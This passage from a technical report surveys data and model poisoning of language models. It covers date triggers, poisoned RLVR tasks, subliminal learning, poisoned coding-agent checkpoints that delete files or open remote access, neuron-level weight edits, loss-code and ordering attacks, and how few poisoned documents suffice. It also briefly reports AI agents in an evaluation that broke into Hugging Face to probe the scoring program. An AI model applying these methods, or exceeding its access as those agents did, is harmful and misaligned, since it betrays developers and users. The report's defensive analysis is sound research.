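A backdoor can also respond to triggers that were not in the training data. Fu and colleagues added a line giving the current year to every prompt. Comparisons dated 2022 and 2023 were clean, while those dated 2024 and 2025 taught the model to be unhelpful. Llama-3-8b's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. It was 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, two years that had not appeared in training. Searching prompts for the two poisoned years would therefore miss later years that also activate the backdoor.

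*PoisonBench* compared DPO with four related methods on one model, using an attack that lowered the quality of triggered answers. Quality fell by an average of 30 points with DPO and by 23 to 29 points with the others. The most resistant method, IPO, is designed to reduce overfitting. A variant built to tolerate noisy labels did barely better than DPO. All five methods train directly on comparisons, so the test does not show whether DPO is more vulnerable than training with a reward model. Comparing these results with Rando and Tramèr's experiment does not show this either, because the two studies differed in the attackers' powers, the payloads and the measures of success.

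DPO may not pass on everything the attacker teaches. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports an experiment in which 10 percent of the comparisons favoured unprompted criticism of AI whenever the subject came up. The attack made such criticism more common in both models tested, but the preference they had learned carried over only partly to their answers.

The loss helps explain this gap, because it depends on how probable one answer is relative to the other. Suppose the attacker's answer has a probability of one in a million and the rejected answer two in a million. Training can reverse their order by making the rejected answer a tenth as likely, without making the attacker's answer more likely. The model would then rank the two as the attacker wanted but still almost never write the attacker's answer. A test of a poisoned model must therefore sample its answers, not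 only compare the probabilities of answers from the training set.

### Reinforcement learning with automatic checks

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each of the model's attempts, for example by comparing a numerical answer with the known solution or running tests on code. Developers take many of the tasks from public collections, so an attacker can contribute a task without changing the checker. The attacker's task contains only a prompt and a correct solution.

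A common algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt each task several times. It gives attempt i the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r)/(standard deviation of r),

where rᵢ is its reward, and makes attempts with positive weights more probable. If two of eight attempts pass, each of those gets a weight of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the rewards are identical and there is nothing to learn. A poisoned task therefore works only if the model already behaves as the attacker wants in some attempts, and if those attempts pass more often than the rest.

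Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, designed tasks that meet both conditions. Each task combined an ordinary question with a harmful request so that a model that refused also lost its reward for the question. The checker worked correctly, but it graded only the solution to the ordinary question, so training also reinforced the harmful text that came with a correct solution. Guo and colleagues chose the tasks by trying them on other open models, so the attacker did not need to know which model the victim would train.

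One study added 200 poisoned tasks to each of three collections of 8,000 to 13,000 questions in mathematics, science and programming, about 2 percent of the data. Averaged over five models and the three collections, the poisoned models gave harmful answers to 69 percent of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Models trained only on the clean tasks did so for 15 percent of the same requests, so the wording of the trigger does not explain the difference. On ordinary tasks and on harmful requests without the trigger, the poisoned models' results stayed close to those of the clean models.

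The evidence on this stage is thin. Guo and colleagues describe their attack as the first of its kind. Their main tests covered models of at most 14 billion weights, fixed lists of questions and one type of payload. Their result does not show what an attacker could do through a sandbox, a search engine or a simulated user, the kinds of environment that K2-Horizon's developers used. In a search environment, for instance, someone who writes a web page might influence training without contributing a task.

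Researchers have studied poisoned rewards for longer in robots and other systems that don't use language, but they often assume a stronger attacker. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) describes one attack, SleeperNets, in which the attacker observes completed runs and then alters selected states and rewards before the system learns from them. An employee who maintains a language model's scoring program might be able to do this, but someone who uploads mathematics problems can't. High success rates in that literature are therefore little evidence of what an uploader could achieve.

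### Synthetic data and subliminal learning

When one model (the teacher) writes another's training data, the supplier is whoever controls the teacher. That could be the company that trained it, the engineer who wrote its instructions, or an attacker who poisoned it earlier. Inspecting the teacher's output may not be enough to catch a payload, because work on subliminal learning by Cloud and colleagues (2025) suggests that a payload need not be visible in the text.

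Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the central experiment. They instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out every reply that contained anything other than three-digit numbers and separators. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about the animal. They asked the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", sampled 100 answers to each, and counted how many named the teacher's animal. In some settings, the student had acquired the teacher's preference from the numbers alone.

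According to *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026), Cloud and colleagues' explanation requires the teacher and the student to start from the same weights. In a simplified version of the argument, both start at θ₀, and L is a loss that is lower the more strongly a model shows the trait.

1. The teacher acquires the trait through one small training step. Its weights become θ₀ + εΔ, where ε is small and Δ = −∇L(θ₀) is the direction that lowers L fastest.
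2. On any input, such as a list of numbers, the teacher's output now differs from the original model's by about εJΔ. The matrix J describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights.
3. The student takes one small step, of size η, towards imitating that output. If the imitation loss is half the squared difference between the outputs, its weights move by ηεJᵀJΔ.
4. To first order, the student's step changes L by −ηε‖JΔ‖², which cannot be positive.

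The student therefore moves towards the trait, or at least not away from it, even though the inputs are unrelated to it. If the student and teacher start from different weights, their matrices differ, so the expression in step 4 is no longer a square and can be positive or negative.

This argument establishes the direction of the change but not its size, and it covers only one very small step. It also assumes that the teacher acquired its trait through training, whereas Nief and colleagues gave their teacher the trait through an instruction. They cite other work that traced the signal in the data to a small number of tokens where teachers with different biases would make different predictions. Excluding those tokens from the student's training removed the effect.

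A replication found subliminal learning in more cases than the original work on open models, but also found it fragile. The replication used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, whose capacity depends on a number called the rank. A preference for cats passed on most strongly at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not pass on at all. Training all the weights made the effect disappear. The effect appeared in models from the Qwen and Gemma families but not in Llama 3.1.

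The effect also depended on the system prompt. An untrained Qwen model named wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers. After training at rank 32 on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, the student named them in 50.4 percent of its answers when tested with the training system prompt, but in only 12.9 percent with no system prompt. In this report's terms, the system prompt acted as a trigger, although nobody had chosen it for that purpose. A developer may well use one standard prompt for both training and release, in which case the preference could also appear in the released model.

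Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA and an unstable way to transmit behaviour. This fairly describes the open models they tested, but it may not apply to OpenAI's models, in which Cloud and colleagues found strong and consistent effects using the company's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models, so outsiders cannot check whether the same explanation applies.

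A teacher from a different model family would break the condition in the mathematical argument, but this may not be a sufficient defence. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* cites an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which a dataset of concise answers transferred biases between model families. None of the defences they tried reliably detected the biases from the data. Later work attributes this transfer to meaning in the text, unlike the transfer through numbers, so a better filter might in principle detect it.

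Passing a filter therefore does not prove that synthetic data is safe. If a teacher model instructed to distrust Halden wrote a set of arithmetic exercises, every exercise could be correct, and a filter for mentions of kettles would remove nothing. Nobody has shown that distrust of one company would pass to a student through such exercises. The biased teacher wrote the entire fine-tuning set in the animal experiments, which therefore do not show what happens when its output makes up 1 percent. To judge the risk, a developer needs a record of which model wrote each item, what instructions it had, and whether it shares a base model with the student. The poison count should include everything a compromised teacher wrote, however harmless it looks.

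## Model files, training code and machines

The attackers described so far mostly supply data and do not change the developer's training procedure. An attack by someone who controls that procedure is called model poisoning, and it is not limited by the number of documents the attacker can supply.

In pretraining every token counts equally in the loss, so 250 documents among 100 million of equal length supply 2.5 millionths of it. Someone who controls the training program can choose a different objective, such as

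L = L_clean + λ·L_backdoor + μ·L_hide.

L_clean is the average loss on honest examples, and L_backdoor is the average loss on poisoned ones. L_hide is high when the model shows signs that a known detector can pick up. The attacker sets λ and μ. With λ = 1, the 250 documents count for as much as all the other documents combined. An outsider could match that only by getting 400,000 copies of each into the corpus. An attacker who controls the procedure can also choose which words of a poisoned example the model learns from, change weights by hand after training, and test the result and try again.

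People in very different positions have some or all of these powers.

| Position | What the attacker controls | When her control ends |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of a checkpoint | The weights and all the training behind them | When she publishes the file |
| Author of a software dependency | Whatever her code does inside the victim's training run | When the victim removes the package |
| Outsourced trainer | The whole training run | When she delivers the model |
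| Participant in shared training | Her own contributions to the run | When the others exclude her |
| Insider | Whatever her permissions cover, perhaps at several stages | When she loses access |

In the NIST guide's index, Vassilev and colleagues list model poisoning of generative AI only under supply-chain attacks. That heading fits the first two rows better than the last.

### Malicious code and malicious weights

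A downloaded model can harm its user through malicious code or poisoned weights. Some file formats, including Python's pickle, can hold code that runs as soon as the user loads the file. Malware scanners can look for such code, and users can avoid it by choosing a format that stores only numbers and their labels. Some models also come with custom code that users have to run, which needs its own inspection. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code from poisoned weights, which contain no program but make the model give a learned response to a trigger. Malware scanners cannot detect poisoned weights in a file that holds only numbers.

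Poisoned weights no longer seem the lesser danger, because a coding agent can do more than a chat model, which can only write text. A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that shows the model a user's files, offers it tools and carries out the actions it requests. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, warns that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead such agents to run an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed experiment by researchers at Microsoft and Northeastern University, three of whom also co-wrote the post.

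In the attack that Syros and colleagues studied, the attacker fine-tunes an open model and publishes the checkpoint with a claim that it is good at some task. After that, she cannot choose who downloads it or which harness they run. The trigger is a fixed keyword that appears when the model lists or reads files. The payload is a properly formatted request that the harness executes, often with all of the user's permissions. The researchers tried three payloads: one deleted the working folder, one leaked the user's later commands, and one opened the machine to remote access.

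They started from coding tasks that a larger model had solved, and planted the trigger keyword and payload in copies of some of the records. For each poisoned record, they added a matching clean one without the keyword, so the model would learn to react to the keyword and not to the files around it. In the poisoned records, they computed the loss only on what the model wrote after the trigger. They finished with a short run of reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks, to repair the damage that fine-tuning had done to the model's general ability. Someone who only contributes records to another developer's dataset controls neither the loss nor the reinforcement learning.

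Syros and colleagues report poison rates of 25 and 50 percent, measured against the clean records alone. When the matching records are included, poisoned records make up about 17 and 25 percent of all training examples. An outside contributor could rarely reach such a share, but a supplier could because it assembles the whole set.

On new tasks from the training collection, the payload ran and had its effect in 86 to 100 percent of trials at both rates. On five public code repositories, which were a harder test, the average success rate was 33 to 63 percent at the lower rate and 84 to 95 percent at the higher one, depending on the payload and the model. An attacker or defender who tested only on tasks from that collection would therefore have overestimated how often the backdoor worked. The payload almost never appeared without the keyword, except that the larger model trained for remote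 access produced it in a quarter of the clean trials on one repository.

The models wrote out their reasoning before acting, and the poisoned records included sentences in which the model acknowledged the trigger and the payload. When Syros and colleagues removed those sentences, the attack's success rate on the five repositories fell from 95 to 1 percent for the smaller model and from 84 to 0 percent for the larger. This version of the attack therefore leaves evidence in the model's reasoning, but other versions may not. Syros and colleagues cite earlier work, by an overlapping group, in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked harmless.

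A buyer is more likely to look at benchmark scores. The table shows the two models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, before and after the attack that leaked commands.

| Model and stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 31.0 | 42.9 | – |
| 4B, after poisoned fine-tuning | 24.1 | 38.1 | 94.8% |
| 4B, after 12 steps of reinforcement learning | 35.6 | 40.9 | 96.2% |
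| 9B, original | 40.9 | 54.3 | – |
| 9B, after poisoned fine-tuning | 35.8 | 47.4 | 84.1% |
| 9B, after 22 steps of reinforcement learning | 36.5 | 47.3 | 83.8% |

Syros and colleagues write that poisoned models can outperform the clean baseline, which would give victims a reason to adopt them, but this holds only for the smaller model on one benchmark. The larger model's scores hardly recovered, mainly because it ran out of time more often. Excluding runs that timed out, it beat the original on TerminalBench-Lite and came within 1.3 points on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison also favors the poisoned models because the originals did not get the extra reinforcement learning. An honest supplier who gave the original models the same training might have achieved even better results.

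The backdoor worked in harnesses that the attacker had not trained for, though less well. In one comparison, the attack succeeded in 97 and 91 percent of trials under Claude Code, the harness used in training. The rates fell to 74 and 77 percent under Pi, a similar harness, and to 37 and 63 percent under Codex, which expects commands in a different form. Syros and colleagues also built a version that needed both the keyword and a tool that only Claude Code offers. It succeeded in 63 percent of trials with the smaller model and 95 percent with the larger, but never when they removed the tool or switched to Pi. A developer who tests a model in one harness and uses it in another could miss such a backdoor.

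Both models are small and belong to the Qwen3.5 family. As with any unusual trigger, somebody also has to get the keyword into the victim's files after the model is released. Syros and colleagues conclude that training on benign tasks is not an effective defence, but in their experiments the attacker ran that training herself and stopped after at most 22 steps. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiments suggest that safety training is not an effective defence either.

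The trigger can be the codebase itself rather than a keyword. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by the security company AISLE, demonstrates this. Its models repaired faulty code correctly in every project, but in the Linux kernel they also inserted a line that printed a harmless message. The models recognised the kernel from its file paths and coding style, so an attacker doesn't have to plant anything in the victim's files.

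Such a trigger may also be hard for scanners to find. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), Microsoft's tool extracts text a model has memorised and ranks fragments of it as possible triggers by their effect on the model's attention and output. The tool needs the model files and works best when a backdoor always produces the same output. A backdoor triggered by the style of a whole project may leave no fragment for it to rank.

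### Editing weights by hand

An attacker who can write to a model file may not have to train anything. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (November 2026) introduced Lazarus, a technique that plants a backdoor by changing fewer than ten neurons.

A neuron in a language model computes one number from the model's internal state and adds a fixed pattern to that state in proportion to the number. Many neurons are almost always inactive, so an attacker can repurpose a few without affecting the model's ordinary work. According to *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), a Russian news report, a simple classifier trained on about 50 examples can detect the trigger from the internal state. The attacker builds that classifier into a neuron and makes the neuron's added pattern strong enough to force the model to write a particular token. A chain of several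 such neurons can spell out a command.

TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* describes a test on an agent with 8 billion weights that was repairing a web server. The agent worked normally for three turns. Then a routine connection error from the server triggered the model to issue a terminal command to download and run an outside program. In another demonstration, the trigger was the arrival of 2027.

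The attacker needs only enough computing power to run the model and permission to overwrite the file. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) notes that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide that permission, so models a company builds for itself are also exposed. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

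Comparing the file with the original is the most reliable way to detect such an edit, because ordinary fine-tuning changes most weights a little, whereas Lazarus changes a few by a lot. This requires a clean original, so it fails if the supplier made the edit before the first release. Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents can spot suspicious edits when asked to look. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objects that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs, and that catching experimental edits does not show that the agents would catch edits designed to evade them.

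Li and colleagues found that weight-editing attacks that had worked on earlier models lost much of their effect on modern open models. The public accounts of Lazarus describe a few demonstrations, so it is too early to say whether it works more reliably than those attacks or just happened to suit the models Microsoft chose.

### Models that record later training data

A supplier can also use a checkpoint to steal data. Companies often fine-tune downloaded models on private records, and *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) showed that a tampered model can store some of those records in its weights.

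Their attack uses the way training changes a neuron. Suppose that a neuron with weights w and offset b receives the input x and computes

h = max(0, w·x + b).

The attacker sets w and b so that h is positive for only an occasional input and zero for the rest. Let g be the rate at which the loss rises with h. When the neuron fires, one step of plain gradient descent with step size η changes w by −ηg·x and b by −ηg. Dividing the change in w by the change in b gives x exactly. If x is (2, −1, 3) and ηg is 0.1, then w changes by (−0.2, 0.1, −0.3) and b by −0.1. The attacker knows the original values, so they can calculate these changes and recover the input.

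Later examples would normally blur the record. But the same step also lowers the neuron's response to x by ηg(‖x‖² + 1), so if the attacker has made g large and positive, the neuron switches off after capturing one example and later training doesn't change it. In a language model, x is an internal representation of the text, so the attacker also has to set up the earlier layers so that the words can be recovered from x. Feng and Tramèr did this for transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

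The exact division fails if two examples set off the neuron in the same step, because their inputs are then mixed. It also fails with training methods that rescale each weight's change separately, such as the widely used Adam. The attacker has to see the fine-tuned weights, which she can do if the victim publishes them. Feng and Tramèr also describe an attack that works without seeing the weights, using only queries.

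Differential privacy, a method that adds random noise during training, puts a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about a single record. Developers often accept a loose limit because known attacks learn far less than it allows. Feng and Tramèr showed that an attacker who tampers with the starting model can learn nearly as much as the limit allows, so a company that accepts a loose limit has to trust the supplier of its starting model.

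### Dependencies and the loss function

Training programs depend on dozens of software packages that other people maintain. In November 2026, an attacker published two malicious releases of a Microsoft toolkit for building AI agents. The toolkit had about 190,000 downloads a month. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026), the planted code ran whenever Python started, even if no program used the toolkit. It copied credentials for cloud services and for Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The attacker was still able to upload the second release after the package index had quarantined the first.

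The reported purpose was theft, not tampering with training. But the same access would have let the attacker alter any Python training program on an affected machine, and a stolen Hugging Face credential could let her replace a checkpoint under someone else's name.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) puts tampered checkpoints and tampered packages under one threat model, which assumes the attacker has white-box knowledge. That assumption is reasonable for someone who supplies a checkpoint, but someone who writes a package may know much less, because the code runs on a stranger's machine with data the writer has never seen.

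*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only the code that computes the loss. She cannot alter the stored data, watch the code run or obtain the finished model. As each batch of examples arrives, her code copies them in memory, adds the backdoor's trigger to the copies, labels them with the answers she wants and computes a second loss on them. An audit of the training data would miss these poisoned examples because they exist only briefly in memory.

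Since she can't watch the run, she also can't tune λ. Her code does this automatically at every step. Let g₁ be the gradient of the ordinary loss, meaning the direction in which it rises fastest, and g₂ that of the backdoor loss. The code finds the mixture

d = α·g₁ + (1 − α)·g₂, with α between 0 and 1,

that has the smallest length, and moves the weights against d. That mixture never points against either gradient, so a sufficiently small step raises neither loss. The model learns the backdoor without sacrificing its ordinary task, and a third loss can teach it to evade a known detector.

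Some of the resulting backdoors worked without any change to later inputs. One model classified film reviews normally but labelled them positive when they mentioned a certain director, much as the kettle attacker wants a company's name to trigger her claim. Another model counted the people in a picture but identified them instead when the trigger was present. The experiments used image and text classifiers. The loss code in a language model's training program is just as easy to change in principle, but attackers must still write in advance a rule that turns text they haven't seen into useful poisoned examples.

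### Attacks that only change the order

Even if a developer verifies the data, the loss and the architecture, an attacker might still be able to change the order of the training examples. Training processes examples in small batches, normally drawn at random so that each batch resembles the whole dataset. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov et al., 2021) considers an attacker who controls only this order.

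A model with a single weight w shows why the order of training examples matters. It learns the average of its data by moving w a tenth of the way towards each example in turn. The data are 50 examples of +1 and 50 of −1, all genuine and each used once, so the right answer is 0. In random order, w ends up somewhere around 0. If all the −1s come first, w finishes at about 0.99, and if they come last, at about −0.99.

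Planting a backdoor by reordering the training data takes more calculation than simpler reordering attacks. The attacker works out which way the weights would move if the model trained on a poisoned batch, then searches the clean data for a batch that moves them in nearly the same direction. Shumailov and colleagues found that this can introduce a backdoor even though no training example contains the trigger. They also found that simpler orderings slowed learning, and that a single badly ordered pass through the data could undo all earlier progress.

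The attacker must be able to compute those directions, either on the victim's model or on a substitute she trains herself. The benchmarks were also tiny compared with current language models, whose batches hold millions of tokens, making it harder to assemble an unrepresentative batch. The attack is useful mainly as a limiting case, because it adds no poisoned examples and the dataset still matches any hash taken beforehand. A developer could prevent it by fixing the random order in advance and checking that the run followed it.

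### The denoising objective of image generators

Image generators offer a clear case of a backdoor that data alone would not produce. To train a diffusion model, the software takes a picture x₀, draws random noise ε and mixes them:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ·x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ)·ε.

The number ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t increases, so the picture gradually disappears into noise. The network sees xₜ and t and has to estimate the noise, and training reduces the squared error

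‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖²,

where ε_θ is the network's estimate. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step.

Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, call their attack BadDiffusion. It changes both formulas for a share of the examples. The attacker picks a target picture y and an image r that contains the trigger, and the altered program computes

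x′ₜ = √ᾱₜ·y + (1 − √ᾱₜ)·r + √(1 − ᾱₜ)·ε

and reduces

‖ε + cₜ·r − ε_θ(x′ₜ, t)‖², with cₜ = √(1 − ᾱₜ)/(1 + √αₜ) and αₜ = ᾱₜ/ᾱₜ₋₁.

As t increases, the target fades out and the trigger image fades in. The network learns to predict the noise plus the portion of the trigger image, up to about half, that each later cleaning step must remove. If generation starts from noise with the trigger added, these steps remove both and leave y. The model still produces ordinary pictures from ordinary noise. Chou and colleagues found that an attacker could do this with little computation by fine-tuning a clean model.

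Someone who only uploads pictures to a public dataset cannot carry out BadDiffusion. She controls x₀ and perhaps a caption, but the training program draws the noise, mixes it in and sets the network's target output. No picture she uploads can make the program add cₜ·r to that target. The attacker must therefore be a supplier, a hired trainer or someone else who can change the code, so BadDiffusion's success rates are weak evidence about attacks that plant pictures on the web. Using the backdoor also requires access, because the starting noise usually comes from the software that runs the model rather than the user's prompt.

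### Training on other people's machines

A company that hires an outside trainer gives that trainer every power discussed so far. The company can test the model it gets back, but the trainer can run the same tests first. For some kinds of model, cryptographers have also constructed backdoors that no efficient test can find. The company would learn more by repeating part of the run from saved checkpoints and comparing the results, provided it has the code, the data, the random choices and enough machines.

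In shared training, many participants each do part of the work, and none of them controls the whole. In the simplest arrangement, n participants start from the same weights θ, each computes a change Δᵢ on its own data, and a coordinator applies the average:

θ′ = θ + (1/n)·ΣΔᵢ.

In federated learning, one participant in a hundred can have more than 1 percent of the influence on the model. *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan et al., 2018) points out that she can multiply her contribution before the coordinator averages it with the others. If the current weights are θ and she wants θ*, she submits n·(θ* − θ), where n is the number of participants. The average then puts the model at θ*, plus the sum of the honest participants' changes divided by n. The coordinator can cap the size of each submission, which forces the attacker to work over many rounds. A threat model for federated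 learning therefore has to state the cap as well as the number of dishonest participants.

Decentralised reinforcement learning of language models needs much less communication, because participants can send one another text instead of weights. The Prime Intellect team trained a model with 32 billion weights this way in *INTELLECT-2* (2025), using the machines of contributors it had no reason to trust. These machines generated attempts at tasks, and the project's own machines updated the weights. To catch cheats, the project required a compact record of the network's internal activity with each attempt and checked it against its own calculation. This check can show that an attempt came from the right model, but not that the tasks or the scoring program can be trusted.

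Without a check of that kind, a dishonest participant can corrupt the other participants' models. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studies participants who exchange attempts and train on them with GRPO, the algorithm described earlier. The attacker sends correct solutions with unwanted text added. The checking program rewards the correct answer, so the honest participants' models learn the added text along with it. On mathematics and programming tasks, the attack succeeded in up to 100 percent of cases after as few as 50 rounds of training.

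This attack resembles the poisoned tasks of Guo and colleagues, except that the attacker writes the harmful text, whereas in their attack the victim's model had to write it before training could reinforce it. If all participants train the same model, they can check each attempt against that model and reject any it would not plausibly have written. If they train different models, they need a judge that reads the text. Blagoev and colleagues report that their defences stopped up to 100 percent of attacks, though an attacker who knew the defence could presumably choose wording closer to what the model would write.

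### Insiders and intruders

An employee may hold several of these positions at once. If she can edit the filters, the training code and the stored checkpoints, she can plant a behaviour at one stage, protect it at the next and remove the record of both. How much she can change is hard to express as a number of training examples, so a threat model could instead list what she can change without a second person's approval, and for how many training steps.

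Banerjee, who writes on AI policy, distinguishes sabotage from what he calls model subversion, in which the attacker embeds particular behaviours, such as a general ideological bias, a basic backdoor or a "secret loyalty" (a sophisticated hidden allegiance). He also warns that known cases of successful sabotage are a biased sample, because victims keep quiet and the best operations go unnoticed. The lack of a public case of an insider poisoning a large language model is therefore weak evidence that it has not happened.

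An intruder can gain the same permissions as an insider. In July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report on the incident concluded that the attackers were probably AI agents that the company was running in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a research organisation that investigated independently, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked. These findings are not evidence that the agents altered hosted models or datasets. To rule out tampering, an investigator would have to know which files the intruders had permission to overwrite, and compare those files' current hashes with hashes recorded before the attack.

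A list of insiders who can change a laboratory's training program may now have to include AI systems as well as employees. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026.

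## How much poison is needed

The share of the training data an attacker controls matters much more to an outsider than to an insider who can edit the training program. Researchers long assumed that an outsider needed some minimum share. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual figures for image classifiers as 5 percent of the training set for a backdoor and 20 percent for an attack meant to cause errors in general. One backdoor attack on an image generator had needed half the data. If a model is trained on hundreds of millions of pictures, even 1 percent is millions of pictures, so most people thought an ordinary attacker could not poison such a model.

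Language model researchers used smaller shares but kept the assumption. According to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), most earlier backdoor studies set the poison rate at 5 percent or less because an outsider controls little of the data and has to avoid notice. A 2024 experiment on pretraining used 0.1 percent.

An experiment on a dataset of fixed size cannot test this assumption. When the experimenter raises the poison rate from 1 to 5 percent, the number of poisoned examples also rises about fivefold, so the experimenter cannot tell which of the two matters. The preference-training experiment in which a backdoor appeared at 5 percent has this limitation. To separate the two effects, an experiment has to vary the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed.

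### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, did this at the largest scale so far for pretraining. The figure of 250 documents in earlier examples comes from their experiment. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and trained with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

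Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. Souly and colleagues chose this gibberish as the payload partly because they could measure its effect during pretraining. They could not have tested at that stage whether a trigger made the model stop refusing harmful requests, because a base model has not yet learned to refuse them.

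To test a model, they gave it 300 openings with and without the trigger, and sampled continuations at temperature 1, which means drawing each token with the probability that the model assigned to it. They then compared the perplexity of the two sets. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)).

A perplexity of 50 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as draws from 50 equally likely candidates. When perplexity rose by more than 50, the text was noticeably broken, and the team counted the attack as successful.

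The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase was more than 200 at every model size by the end of training. The same 250 documents affected the largest model as badly as the smallest, even though the largest had read more than 20 times as much clean text. With 500 documents, the backdoor also appeared at about the same point in training at every size, after the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents.

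The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the 260 billion tokens that the largest model trained on. The table compares these 250 documents with the number an attacker would need to make up a constant 0.1 percent of the training tokens.

| Weights | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% of tokens |
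|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

The smallest successful count that the team tried was 250, so the real threshold for this payload could be anywhere between 100 and 250.

An increase of 200 in average perplexity could mean that every continuation was rather garbled, or that a few were extremely garbled and the rest were fine. The result therefore cannot be compared with the attack success rates from other experiments.

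In the main comparison, the larger models were also trained on more data. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which might have cancelled out the dilution of the poison by the extra clean text. In the additional runs, the amount of clean data varied fourfold while model size stayed the same, and the attack worked about equally well, which is evidence against this explanation.

### Packing poison into one batch

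Souly and colleagues next tried a payload that requires the model to write fluent text. They took a checkpoint from halfway through the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and resumed pretraining on data that included poisoned examples. In these, the text switched from English to German after three invented Latin-sounding words. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1 to 5 percent. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, whatever the share.

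The amount of clean text the model had already been trained on made no difference either. Souly and colleagues took checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into Pythia's original run and trained each one, at the same learning rate, on batches made entirely of poison. After four batches, all of them had learned the backdoor well.

Four of those batches contain 4,096 examples, far more than 250. The payload was different, but putting so many poisoned examples in each batch may also have made much of the poison ineffective. Training combines all the examples in a batch into one change to the weights, so a thousand poisoned examples in one batch produce a single step. In the Pythia runs, the denser the poison in each batch, the more poisoned examples the attack needed. Souly and colleagues suggest that an attack requires a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data,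 but they did not test this directly.

Packing, where poisoned documents share a batch, is unlikely to affect an attacker who plants text on the web. Pythia's full run had 143,000 batches. If 250 poisoned documents are distributed among them at random, the chance that any two share a batch is about 20 percent. An attacker who poisons a small fine-tuning set or controls the order of the data would have to take packing into account.

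### Fine-tuning with more clean data

The fine-tuning experiments vary the amount of clean data much more widely. In one, Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open Meta model, to answer harmful requests when a trigger followed them. For every poisoned example, they added a harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal, and mixed both kinds with harmless instructions. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

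The team fitted a formula to the results,

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β),

where ASR is the attack success rate, n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, a success rate of 80 percent takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that quite different formulas can fit the same points, so nobody should use this one to predict the requirement for a dataset of a billion.

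They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to give GPT-3.5 Turbo the language-switching backdoor. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples produced success rates above 80 percent, again in datasets of 1,000 to 100,000. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, mattered more than the amount of clean data. When they reduced the learning rate sixteenfold, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90.

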